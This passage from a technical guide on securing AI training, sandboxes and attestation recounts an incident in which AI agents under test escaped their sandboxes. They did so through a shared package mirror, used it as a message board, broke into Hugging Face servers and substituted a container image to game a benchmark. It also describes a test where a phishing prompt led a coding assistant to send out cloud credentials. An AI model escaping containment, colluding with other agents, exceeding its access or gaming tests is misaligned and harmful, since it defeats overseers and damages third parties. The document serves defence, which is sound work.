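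A similar flaw affected the Trainer, the part of Hugging Face's transformers library that runs training jobs. To resume after a crash, the Trainer reloads a file that holds the state of its random number generator. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1839*, a malicious version of this file could run code, because the loading safeguard had no effect with PyTorch versions below 2.6. OSV's *CVE-2026-1839* (2026) gives the flaw a moderate score of 6.5, since the attacker first has to get the file into the victim's checkpoint.

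If several jobs share a checkpoint directory, one compromised job can easily plant a malicious checkpoint that the others load. Giving each job its own output directory prevents this. Malicious code can still survive a restart in a checkpoint that the same job later reopens, so operators should also update PyTorch and the Trainer.

### Signing an adapter with its base

The engine multiplies an adapter's two small matrices, B and A, scales the product, and adds it to a weight matrix W from the base model. The result is W + (α/r)BA, where r is the adapter's rank and α is a number from its settings. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 adapter has only 0.8 per cent as many numbers as W. But BA has the same dimensions as W, so the adapter can change every number in W. Although it can't change them all independently, that limit didn't stop Red Hat's adapter from making a model email out confidential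 research.

Testers approve the sum of the base weights and the adapter, so the adapter's signed statement has to include the base's digest. Suppose that one number in W is 5 and the adapter adds −2. The testers approved a model with 3 in that place. If somebody later replaces the base with one that has 9 there, the engine computes with 7, which nobody has tested. The adapter is unchanged, so a signature on it alone would still be valid. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) found in *ReplayAudit* that when they left the base's fingerprint out of their training records, a provider could swap the base model unnoticed.

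The signature must cover the settings file too. Xia and colleagues trained with α at 16 and r at 8, which doubled their adapter's effect. Anyone who changed α to 64 in that file would quadruple the effect without changing the weights.

A provider that signs each base model and adapter as a pair has to test and sign every customer's adapter again when it replaces the base, and many adapters will need retraining. Serving a quantised copy of the base also creates a new pair, because the engine then computes with slightly different numbers.

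### Why a rebuild doesn't match

The signed record shows the job's inputs and outputs, but it doesn't prove that the training code produced those outputs from those inputs. A customer could check this for an ordinary program with a reproducible build, but the same check usually fails for a model, even when everyone is honest.

Computers round nearly every result, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds them in that order, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of small units and combines the parts in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and sometimes on which unit finishes first.

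*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes. Some chips round once when computing a × b + c, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them. The same seed gives different random numbers on different hardware, and changing the number of GPUs usually changes the order of the training data. Training then amplifies these differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit of the starting weights led to a vastly different final model.

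A developer can remove these causes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes GPU code that gives identical results on every run, with little loss of speed. This helps the company's own engineers find bugs, but an outsider trying to reproduce a run would also need the training data, the software and probably the same hardware.

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further and trained a 1.6-billion-weight model so that anyone can repeat any step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and get the same bits. They fixed the order of every sum and published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a digest for each step. Training ran about five times slower than with standard software, so they used far less data than comparable models had, and their model scores worse than those models.

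Checking the whole run would take a single auditor over two years, since it had roughly 85,000 steps and each would take about 15 minutes on one GPU of the kind Gensyn used. Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. Fine-tuning runs are much shorter, so exact replay is more realistic for them.

### Recomputing a sample

A customer who can't repeat the whole run can check parts of it. Jin and colleagues built AFTUNE to do this for models whose weights the customer may not see.

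Before any contract, the provider publishes a digest of the base model. During training, AFTUNE divides the run into a grid of blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. At the edges of each block, it saves the intermediate results, the weights and the optimiser's state (the running averages that determine how far each weight moves), and immediately sends their digests to the customer. After training, the customer picks blocks at random. A TEE on the provider's side loads each chosen block's saved inputs, repeats the computation and compares the results with the saved outputs. Because the output of one block is the input of the next, the checks form a chain that starts from the published base model and the customer's data.

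The provider has to commit to its digests before it knows which blocks the customer will pick, so it can't falsify only the blocks that nobody will check. The chance of catching it depends mostly on how many blocks the cheating affects. Jin and colleagues calculated the rates below for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,048 training examples, with 128 blocks of four layers and eight steps each.

| What the provider does | Blocks affected | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
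|---|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 64 | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 32 | 5% | 87.3% |
| Uses a different model for one step | 8 | 20% | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 2 | 20%, chosen at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 2 | 10%, all where the examples enter the model | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 1 | 50% | 50.0% |

The audit is therefore good at catching a provider that cheats to save money, because skipping work leaves traces throughout the run. It is much weaker against sabotage, because a saboteur can change a few layers at a single step, and the customer then has to check half the run for an even chance of noticing. The high detection rate for replaced examples is less impressive than it looks, because only 16 of the 128 blocks read the examples, and an audit of a tenth of all blocks, about 13, checks most of those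 16.

Recording slowed the training of the 8-billion-weight model by 21 per cent and that of a 14-billion-weight model by 17 per cent. With AdamW, the most widely used optimiser, it slowed the smaller model's training by 33 per cent. It slowed adapter training by 13 to 17 per cent.

The records need more storage and take longer to check than those figures suggest. The 8-billion-weight run lasted 76 seconds but produced 146 gigabytes of records, so a run with 100,000 examples would produce about 7 terabytes. Checking one block took 48 seconds. Checking seven blocks, about 5 per cent, one after another would take over five minutes, more than four times as long as the training. This is tolerable because the checks need no GPU and can run on many machines at once.

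AFTUNE accepts small differences because the TEE's processor rounds differently from a GPU. An attacker might try to hide a change within that tolerance. In tests, the smallest weight changes that produced a back door were far larger than the rounding errors, so the tolerance seems safe for training.

Xia and colleagues require the auditor's results to match the provider's exactly. The provider trains with settings that always give the same result on the same type of GPU, and the auditor repeats selected steps on a matching machine. The researchers replayed 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched. The settings slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13 per cent on short texts and 50 per cent on long ones. The auditor also has to see the weights and data, so the system suits a company that rents GPUs to fine-tune an open model better than it suits a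 customer of OpenAI.

Their auditor first checks steps where the provider's own records show an unusual jump. When a provider had secretly raised the learning rate, this cut audit time by 49 to 67 per cent compared with choosing steps at random. Skipped steps didn't stand out in the records, and when none ranked as suspicious, the audit took 38 per cent longer.

Replay also reintroduces the risk of loading untrusted files. The auditor needs the complete state of the job, including the optimiser and the random number generator, and the flaw in Hugging Face's Trainer was in loading a file that held this kind of state. Auditors should open a provider's checkpoints as carefully as they would a pickle file from an unknown source.

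### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that it did a computation correctly without revealing the weights or data. Unlike an audit by sampling, the proof can cover every step, but producing it takes a lot of computation. *VeriLoRA* (2025) presents what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof system for training adapters on large language models. Earlier systems handled image models with tens of millions of weights.

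*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds of proving per training step for a rank-8 adapter and 31 seconds for rank 16. At those rates, a job of 10,000 steps would need two to four days of proving on top of the training. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop verified it in less than a fifth of a second.

These figures depend on proving only the small adapter's updates, which by the work's estimate leaves about a tenth as much to prove as full updates would. The figures can't be assumed to hold for much larger models. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needed up to 15 minutes to prove the generation of a single token by a model with 13 billion weights.

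A valid proof or a clean audit shows that the provider followed the agreed training procedure. But if the training data contains a back door, following that procedure exactly will still put it into the model.

### Fine-tuning inside a TEE

The remaining option is to run the whole job in a TEE, so that the provider can neither read the data nor interfere with the training. Jin and colleagues dismiss this as impractical, and they were right about the processor TEEs they used, where training even a small image model took about 30 times as long as it did outside.

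GPUs with their own TEEs have changed this. In an early test on four GPUs, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that turning on the TEEs made each training step take 8.7 times as long on average, because the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent to each other (*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*). After tuning, steps for the largest model still took three times as long. By June 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reported a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent on eight newer GPUs, with models of 41 and 43 billion weights. The tests used different models and divided the work differently, so better hardware probably explains only part of the improvement.

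Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which benefits if the reported slowdown is small, and they measured speed, not security. They found that 8-bit training, which people normally choose to save time, was slower inside the TEE than 16-bit training. Their results cover a single machine. When a job spans several, the TEE blocks the direct route between a GPU and the network, so data has to go through the main processor. They didn't measure the resulting slowdown, but it is likely to be much larger than on one machine.

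Customers can already rent such machines. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes Google Cloud's offerings, including one that lets several organisations train on their pooled data without showing it to each other or to Google. Each organisation can withhold its decryption key until attestation shows that the approved program is running.

For a job that fits on one machine, a TEE now looks like the best choice, since it protects every step and costs less than most of the audits. It also fits the pipeline, because the job can put the digest of its output into the attestation for the signing service to check before it signs. The job still needs no key of its own.

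But the customer must know what the attested program does. A provider that accepts only data can publish its training program once and let outsiders inspect it. If a research team changes its code every day, the digest changes too, and the attestation is useful only to someone who has read that day's version.

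## Confining the code and tools a model uses

A company can review an inference engine before starting it and can at least record the code of a fine-tuning job, but a program that a model writes during a conversation usually runs seconds later, before anyone has read it. Whether the model followed a planted instruction or completed its task in a way nobody intended, the damage depends on what the program can access.

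### A sandbox for one task

Suppose an employee asks the company's assistant for a chart of overdue invoices, and the model writes a Python program to draw it. The harness starts a new microVM, copies in the invoice data, runs the program, copies out the chart and deletes the microVM.

Each program needs a new machine because it could otherwise leave behind an altered Python library that would handle the next employee's data. The program can read its input and Python's own files, and it can write to one empty directory with a size limit. The harness caps processor time, memory and the number of processes, since models sometimes accidentally write endless loops. The program gets no network connection or passwords because it needs neither to draw a chart.

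Many tasks need more than that. A model that repairs software has to download libraries, fetch source code and send back its changes. Each of these steps requires an opening in the sandbox and often a credential.

### Limits on coding assistants

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, often runs on a programmer's own computer, where it has to edit existing files. The programmer can control it by approving each command, but Anthropic warns that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. A sandbox lets the assistant run ordinary commands without asking.

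Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox that limits file and network access. Commands can read and write files in the project's directory but can't change files outside it. They can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic to approved domains and prompts the user about new ones. On Linux, according to Anthropic's setup instructions, a tool called bubblewrap enforces the file limit. An optional system-call filter blocks one type of connection between programs on the same machine.

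The network and file limits depend on each other. Without the network limit, a hijacked assistant could send out the programmer's SSH keys. Without the file limit, it could alter something outside the sandbox and use that to reach the network.

Both limits have gaps. A rule against changing files doesn't stop a program from reading them, so a programmer who keeps cloud passwords in another directory should block that directory explicitly. According to Anthropic's documentation, the proxy checks only the domain, not the traffic. If the approved list includes a site where anyone can post files, a hijacked assistant can post secrets there.

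These limits have to hold even when the instruction comes from the user. InfoQ (2026) reports a test in which a phishing message persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to collect Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. An approval prompt would probably have failed to prevent this, because the employee wanted the command to run. Blocking access to either the credentials file or the outside address would have stopped the transfer.

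InfoQ also describes how a downloaded project's settings file could make Claude Code run a command at start-up, before the user had decided whether to trust the project. Anthropic fixed this by ignoring such settings until the user has decided.

OpenAI says that in the "auto-review" mode of its coding assistant, Codex, a second model examines any tool call that needs extra permissions, then blocks it or asks the user. This may catch a harmful command that a list of allowed domains would let through. But the reviewer can make mistakes, and it may never check calls that misuse permissions the assistant already has. It works better as an addition to file and network limits than as a replacement.

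### Credentials behind a broker

When a task needs a password or key, the safest place to keep it is outside the sandbox. Anthropic's deployment guidance recommends this for agents, which are models that work through many steps on their own. The web version of Claude Code does this for git, the tool programmers use to fetch and submit source code. Git inside the sandbox logs in to a proxy, which checks the request and adds the real access token, so no program in the sandbox holds that token (InfoQ, 2025).

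A broker gives other tools the same protection. If the chart program had to fetch the invoices itself, the exchange could work like this:

1. The program sends the broker a request for one customer's unpaid invoices, with a token that works only at the broker and expires when the task ends.
2. The broker looks up which employee and task the token belongs to. The harness registered these when it created the token, so the program can't claim to be working for someone else.
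3. The broker checks the operation, the customer and the number of records against the employee's permissions.
4. The broker adds the database password, runs the query, logs it and returns only the invoices.

A hostile program that can use a database without holding its password can still make permitted requests until the task ends, but it cannot steal the password. If it held the password, it could send it to someone who might use it for months.

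Checking each request separately can miss leaks caused by a combination of permitted requests. For example, an assistant with permission to read invoices and email suppliers could send one supplier's prices to another. The broker therefore has to record what a task has read and stop the task from sending messages once it has read something confidential.

Narrow tools are easier to secure. A tool that lists a customer's unpaid invoices has only one argument to check. If a tool accepts any database query, the broker has to understand the whole query language, and a mistake in the code that checks queries could expose the database. Because the broker regularly reads hostile input, it should run under its own account and have access only to the database.

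### How OpenAI's test environment worked

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests models' ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

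According to OpenAI's technical report, each run had its own container with a command line, Python and other tools. Containers for these tests had no direct internet access. Because many jobs need to install software, the containers could reach an internal copy of Artifactory, a JFrog product that downloads packages from public sites and stores them. OpenAI wanted to keep the containers from contacting those sites directly and to make installation more reliable.

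A mirror like this protects a build machine well, because the main danger there is a poisoned package coming in. A sandbox also has to stop the programs inside it from getting out, and the mirror was a poor barrier for that. It had internet access, every job could reach it, and jobs could write to it. Many jobs also shared a credential, so the mirror could not distinguish between them.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not get. It left a note in the mirror asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and left their own, and the mirror became a message board. This took no hacking, since the shared credential already allowed it. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the mirror. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and some of the internet access around that time, but the people who later handled the security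 response did not know how much the messages mattered.

On 26 June, agents used a different flaw to give the shared credential administrator rights. The credential was meant only for downloading packages, but it now gave control of the mirror that all the jobs depended on.

### The alert of 27 June

The next day, a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the mirror as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

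The detection had worked, but no rule required anyone to act on the alert. The agents kept their access until their traffic overloaded the mirror late on 4 July. While investigating the outage, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the mirror offline. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the June alert among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

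OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, blocked the known flaw, removed the shared credential from new jobs and limited the requests that agents could send. It restarted the tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents regained internet access through the rebuilt mirror. They also started a new message board by putting messages in the names of folders, which they could create without logging in.

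On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls still blocked the connection, because they did not depend on that machine. The agent then got out through the mirror. A stronger virtual machine would not have closed that route, because the agent could reach the mirror without escaping the container or the virtual machine.

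### What happened at Hugging Face

Once online, agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and shared them on the message board. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that a malicious dataset then exploited the system that processes uploads. That system followed instructions in the dataset's configuration, much as an unsafe loader follows the instructions in a pickle file.

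OpenAI reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrative control across several clusters in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gives a detailed timeline, which Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain benchmark challenges and solutions.

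Hugging Face at first described a single agent system, but it could see only part of the activity. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied records from inside OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face thought the agents were after the benchmark's answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how its scoring worked so that they could fool it.

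Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Removing impossible tasks, or rewarding a model for reporting them, would have given the agents less reason to try to break out of the sandbox, but it would not have made the sandbox secure.

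Deleting the sandbox after each run did little to stop the attack on Hugging Face. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's finding that each short-lived environment started from scratch, but the attack continued because the agents rebuilt their tools and recovered their communication channels. They had saved what they needed on a message board and on public websites. Deleting a sandbox erases a program's saved work only if the program could not store it elsewhere.

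Weaknesses in Hugging Face's own systems made the attack worse. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a setup error had given one shared service account administrator rights on several clusters. But Crosley's *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark* notes that a list of permitted network connections kept the agents out of the production database. Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset system, replaced the exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It also blocked ordinary containers from reaching the cloud's metadata service, from which the agents had obtained credentials.

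### The substituted image

Agents also attacked OpenAI's own software supply chain. Beginning on 9 July, one run used another flaw in the mirror to store content from an outside account under the name of a trusted container image belonging to CyberGym, a related benchmark. Any job that later requested that name could have received the agents' image and run it automatically.

OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no evidence that any job downloaded or ran the image. The agents were trying to run their own commands on the machine they were supposed to break into, which would have let them pass the test. Requesting the image by its digest would have exposed the change.

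### Detection and repair

OpenAI took days to connect its agents with the break-in. On 17 July, after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in the mirror led responders to the ExploitGym runs. That day, agents had found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the mirror, and had used it to regain administrator access. Agents also gained control of an OpenAI research cluster.

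On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after a break-in on its systems, and the companies realised they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

The table sets out how each control failed and what OpenAI did about it.

| Control | Purpose | What defeated it | Replacement |
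|---|---|---|---|
| A container for each run | Keep jobs apart and away from the machines beneath | Agents took over the surrounding virtual machine and communicated through the mirror | A microVM for every job in this environment |
| No direct internet access | Keep jobs off outside networks | The mirror relayed their requests | All outgoing traffic denied at first, then a short list of destinations, enforced by two independent network layers |
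| The mirror as a permitted path | Let jobs install software safely | Previously unknown flaws, and storage that jobs could write to | Removal of the mirror from the environment |
| One credential for many jobs | Let jobs download packages | Any job could use it to post messages, and a flaw turned it into an administrator's credential | Removal from new jobs in early July, before the mirror itself was removed |
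| Monitoring alerts | Bring in people who can stop an attack | On-call staff let the run continue | For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
| A trusted image name | Make jobs run the approved image | A flaw stored other content under that name | Removal of the mirror and its stored images |

One of the two network layers is in the sandbox and the other is in the cluster around it, so the outer layer still restricts an agent that takes over its own machine. OpenAI is also adding controls that stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own network limits. On 19 July, agents with stolen credentials created new connections from OpenAI's cloud to the internet, so a firewall that the attacker could reconfigure would not have been enough.

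OpenAI now also uses software to monitor the models' written reasoning during these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI developed some of its monitoring methods with this incident in mind, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the monitors would detect a different attack.

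The new design still has an internal service that fetches web content for some jobs. In May, agents used an existing OpenAI service of this kind to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up their own internet relay there. OpenAI has restricted the service, but it needs the same scrutiny that the mirror should have had.

### Every reachable service is part of the boundary

OpenAI's containers could not connect to the internet, but they could send requests to the mirror, which could, so the sandbox was only as secure as the mirror. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the same lesson, which follows from Lampson's rule that any program a confined program calls must be trusted or confined.

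To apply the rule, an operator can list every service the sandbox can contact and ask what an attacker would gain by controlling each one. A service with internet access gives the attacker internet access. If several jobs can write to a service, they can use it to communicate. A service that holds powerful credentials can leak them. The operator then has to repeat this for everything those services can contact, until the only services left would give the attacker nothing new.

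A sandbox can still have services. A package mirror, for example, can be fairly safe if the operator splits it in two. An importer with internet access downloads approved packages, and a separate server without internet access provides read-only copies. The sandbox can't contact the importer. An attacker who took over the server still couldn't get online, but could give altered packages to other jobs. Each job should therefore check its packages against approved digests, or high-risk jobs should have their own server.

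The drawback is that a job can't install a package that nobody has imported. If researchers need new packages every day, someone has to approve them quickly, or the researchers will ask for the old mirror back. For tasks with known requirements, the operator can put the packages in the sandbox image beforehand and do without a mirror. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack that the tested agents had not needed access to a caching proxy. That may be true of many ExploitGym tasks, but the same environment served other research that needed packages.

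### An ordinary failure or a new kind of attacker

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the incident an ordinary security failure in which OpenAI gave jobs that might turn hostile a shared service with internet access, then did not act on an alert. Browser developers have long planned for sandboxed pages to turn hostile. If Horatau is right, known methods are enough, and most are affordable. Operators need a read-only mirror, a separate credential for each job and a rule for handling alerts, and agents can keep most of their tools.

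OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking other systems without authorisation, and expects criminals to copy the method. Willison (2026) concludes that the best models, without extra safeguards, will find an exploit if one exists. If so, operators should assume that an agent will eventually break any complicated service. They need to remove services, add independent layers of protection and watch agents constantly, which costs more and leaves the agents with fewer tools. OpenAI paused some training after the incident, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, was still on hold in late August.

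The message board and the ignored alert support Horatau, since neither involved a clever attack. The events after the repair support OpenAI, since agents found a way through the rebuilt mirror less than 47 hours after it came online early on 6 July. Willison notes that JFrog's later update lists eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI staff. Even if a company patches every known flaw in a service like this, agents can still get through by finding new ones. Hugging Face's conclusion falls between the two. It considers the individual weaknesses familiar but thinks agents make them more dangerous by testing so many routes so quickly.

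Schneier asks why OpenAI has not faced charges under US computer crime law and compares the incident to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet. If courts start holding companies responsible for what their agents do, the expense of stronger sandboxes will be easier to justify.

Most companies give their agents easier tasks and leave the usual safeguards on. In OpenAI's later tests, the normal ChatGPT harness and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Even with that reduction, about seven of the 700 agents in the attack would still have taken part. If agents can write to a shared location, one that finds a way out can pass it on to the rest.

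The right amount of protection depends on the task. A program that draws charts can run without network access and lose almost no usefulness. A coding assistant needs packages and source code, so it should get a read-only mirror and a broker that can reach only the assistant's own project. Tests that encourage a model to attack software should run with every package installed in advance, on a network with no connection to anything valuable to the company.

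## Proving to an outside party which software is running

An operator can check signatures and build good sandboxes, but customers can't see any of this because it happens on the operator's own machines. Publishing a signed engine image helps customers only a little, because the signature shows that somebody approved the image but doesn't show that the server is running it.

In attestation, a machine's hardware signs a statement of what software the machine started. An outside party can use this statement as evidence by comparing it with the software they expected.

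### Measured boot

When a server boots, firmware starts a boot loader, which starts the kernel, which starts the engine. In measured boot, each of these stages computes the digest of the next one before running it and sends that digest to a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip. The TPM combines the digest with the value already in one of its registers. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice.

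In a toy version, the register starts at 0. To record a digest, the chip multiplies the register by 10, adds the digest, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. If the boot loader, kernel and engine have the digests 16, 17 and 5, the register goes from 16 to 80 to 29. If somebody alters the kernel so that its digest is 18, the register ends at 39 instead of 29.

The altered kernel can't erase its own digest, because the boot loader recorded it before the kernel ran. It could report a false digest for the next stage, and in the toy version, sending 92 instead of 5 would bring the result back to 29. With a real hash function, nobody knows how to find a number that does this.

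No earlier stage measures the first code to run, so the whole record depends on that code and on the chip. Measured boot also doesn't block anything, so a server with an altered kernel starts normally, and somebody has to check the record to discover the change. Secure boot, which many servers also use, checks each stage's signature and doesn't start any stage that fails the check.

### The signed report

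A TPM can report which software a machine started, but it doesn't stop the machine's administrator from reading the engine's memory. A TEE provides both the report and the memory protection. Intel's SGX protects a single process, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, keeps the host's operating system out, and measures the software loaded into the TEE. It can then sign a report of that measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

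An operator could mislead customers with a genuine report by reusing an old one, or by forwarding one from a well-run machine while sending customers' prompts to a different machine. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard defence. The customer's program sends a random number, called a nonce, and the hardware includes it in the signed report, which shows that the report is new. The report also includes a public key that the TEE has just created. If the customer encrypts the prompt with that key, only the TEE that produced the report can read it.

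The customer's program should check the signature, the nonce, the firmware version and the debug setting, and compare the measurement with an expected value from a reproducible build or from someone the customer trusts. A mistake in this program can undo the whole protection, so Xie and colleagues count it as part of the trusted computing base.

An inference image normally contains no weights, so its measurement doesn't identify the model. To prove which model is running, the engine's loader has to compute the digest of the weights and include it in the attestation report.

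### Releasing the key to the weights

The owner of a secret model can use attestation to put the model on rented machines without showing it to the company that owns them. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the owner encrypts the weights with one key, the data key, and then encrypts the data key with a second key held by a key service. Both encrypted files can sit in ordinary cloud storage. When a server needs the model, the exchange works like this:

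1. The host starts the approved image in a TEE and copies in the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key.
2. The TEE creates a new key pair, keeps the private key in its protected memory, and opens an encrypted connection to the key service.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the image's measurement and the new public key. The TEE sends the report and the encrypted data key to the service.
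4. The service checks the report against the owner's policy. If the report passes, the service decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the TEE's public key.
5. The TEE recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The host relays every message but never sees a usable key. The table shows what happens when something is wrong.

| What the host starts | What the report shows | Result |
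|---|---|---|
| The approved image | An approved measurement, with debugging off | The service releases the key |
| An image with one added line that copies out the weights | An unknown measurement | The service refuses |
| The approved image in debug mode, which lets the host inspect memory | Debugging on | The service refuses, if its policy checks for debugging |
| A retired image with a known flaw | A genuine measurement of the old image | The service refuses only if somebody has removed that measurement from the policy |
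| The approved image, with the host's own public key inserted into the report | A signature that doesn't match | The service refuses |

The retired image is the easiest case to get wrong because it is genuine. An attacker starts the old image, exploits its flaw, and uses it to request the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", and it is the attested version of a rollback to old signed software. Whoever retires an image for a security flaw therefore has to remove its measurement from the policy at the same time.

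### Where to keep the key service

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* points out that the key service ultimately decides whether to trust an environment. An attacker who controls the service can release the key to any program, so where the service runs matters a great deal.

| Location | Main advantage | Who could still get the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
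| The cloud provider's own key service, in the model owner's account | Often supports attestation checks already | The provider, or anyone who can edit the policy | Little extra work |
| A machine that the model owner controls | The provider can't edit the policy | Anyone who breaks into that machine | The owner has to build the service, check reports correctly and secure an outside connection |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Anyone who exploits the program in the TEE or breaks the hardware | Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key may not survive a restart |

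Most companies will choose the cloud provider's service because it is convenient. But a thief who takes over the owner's administrator account can find the encrypted weights, add a line to the key policy and decrypt them without using a TEE. A company worried mainly about outside intruders can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve policy changes. A company that doesn't trust its cloud provider needs to keep the key in one of the other locations, and RAND's two highest security levels in effect require it to stay inside the TEE.

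The key service should log every release of the key, wherever it runs. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the service offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights. Anthropic is exploring designs in which other organisations check the code and run their own key services, so that no single company could release all the keys.

Users' prompts need similar treatment. The user's own program has to check the report and encrypt the prompt so that only the TEE can read it. If the provider instead decrypts the prompt at its gateway and passes it to the TEE, the TEE adds very little protection.

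### Extending the boundary to the GPU

A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so protecting the main processor is not enough. Older GPUs have no protection of their own. An operator can reserve such a GPU for one TEE, but data then travels unencrypted between the processor and the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not completely secure.

Newer GPUs can act as TEEs themselves. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each of its Blackwell GPUs contains a private signing key fixed during manufacture. The virtual machine receives the key to the model only after a checking service verifies reports from both the GPU and the main processor's TEE. The processor and GPU encrypt what they send each other. On the HGX B200 and B300 systems, up to eight GPUs can also encrypt the traffic between them.

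This encryption slows the system somewhat. NVIDIA compared the same system with protection on and off, using Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion weights, at 8-bit precision. The server was an HGX B300 with Intel TDX, and the engine was SGLang 0.5.12. The table shows how much throughput fell.

| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out |
|---|---|---|
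| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises 98 per cent of normal speed, but only two of these 14 tests reached it. The average loss was about 4 per cent. At the largest loss, 7.5 per cent, an operator would need about 8 per cent more GPUs to serve the same users, which is still a modest increase. NVIDIA sells the hardware, so it has an interest in the results. The software it tested also included recent changes designed to reduce this overhead, so an operator with an older engine may lose more. NVIDIA also lists the wait for the first token among its measurements but publishes no figures for it.

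Anthropic is researching a design for chips that lack full support. Most of the inference server would run outside the trusted part and handle only encrypted data. A small loader in a separate virtual machine would decrypt the data, pass it to the chip, and return encrypted results. The loader would accept only programs signed by a build server that ensures several engineers have reviewed them. Anthropic's engineers could then change most of the server daily without changing the trusted part.

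Anthropic acknowledges two gaps in the design. It relies on the companies that supply the computers to secure the building and the hypervisor, because sharing encrypted memory with these chips isn't yet well established. A second server, which turns prompts into tokens, also has to read users' text, so it needs equally good protection.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In June 2024, Apple announced a service for requests too demanding for an iPhone's own model. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a design in which the user's device checks which software the service is running.

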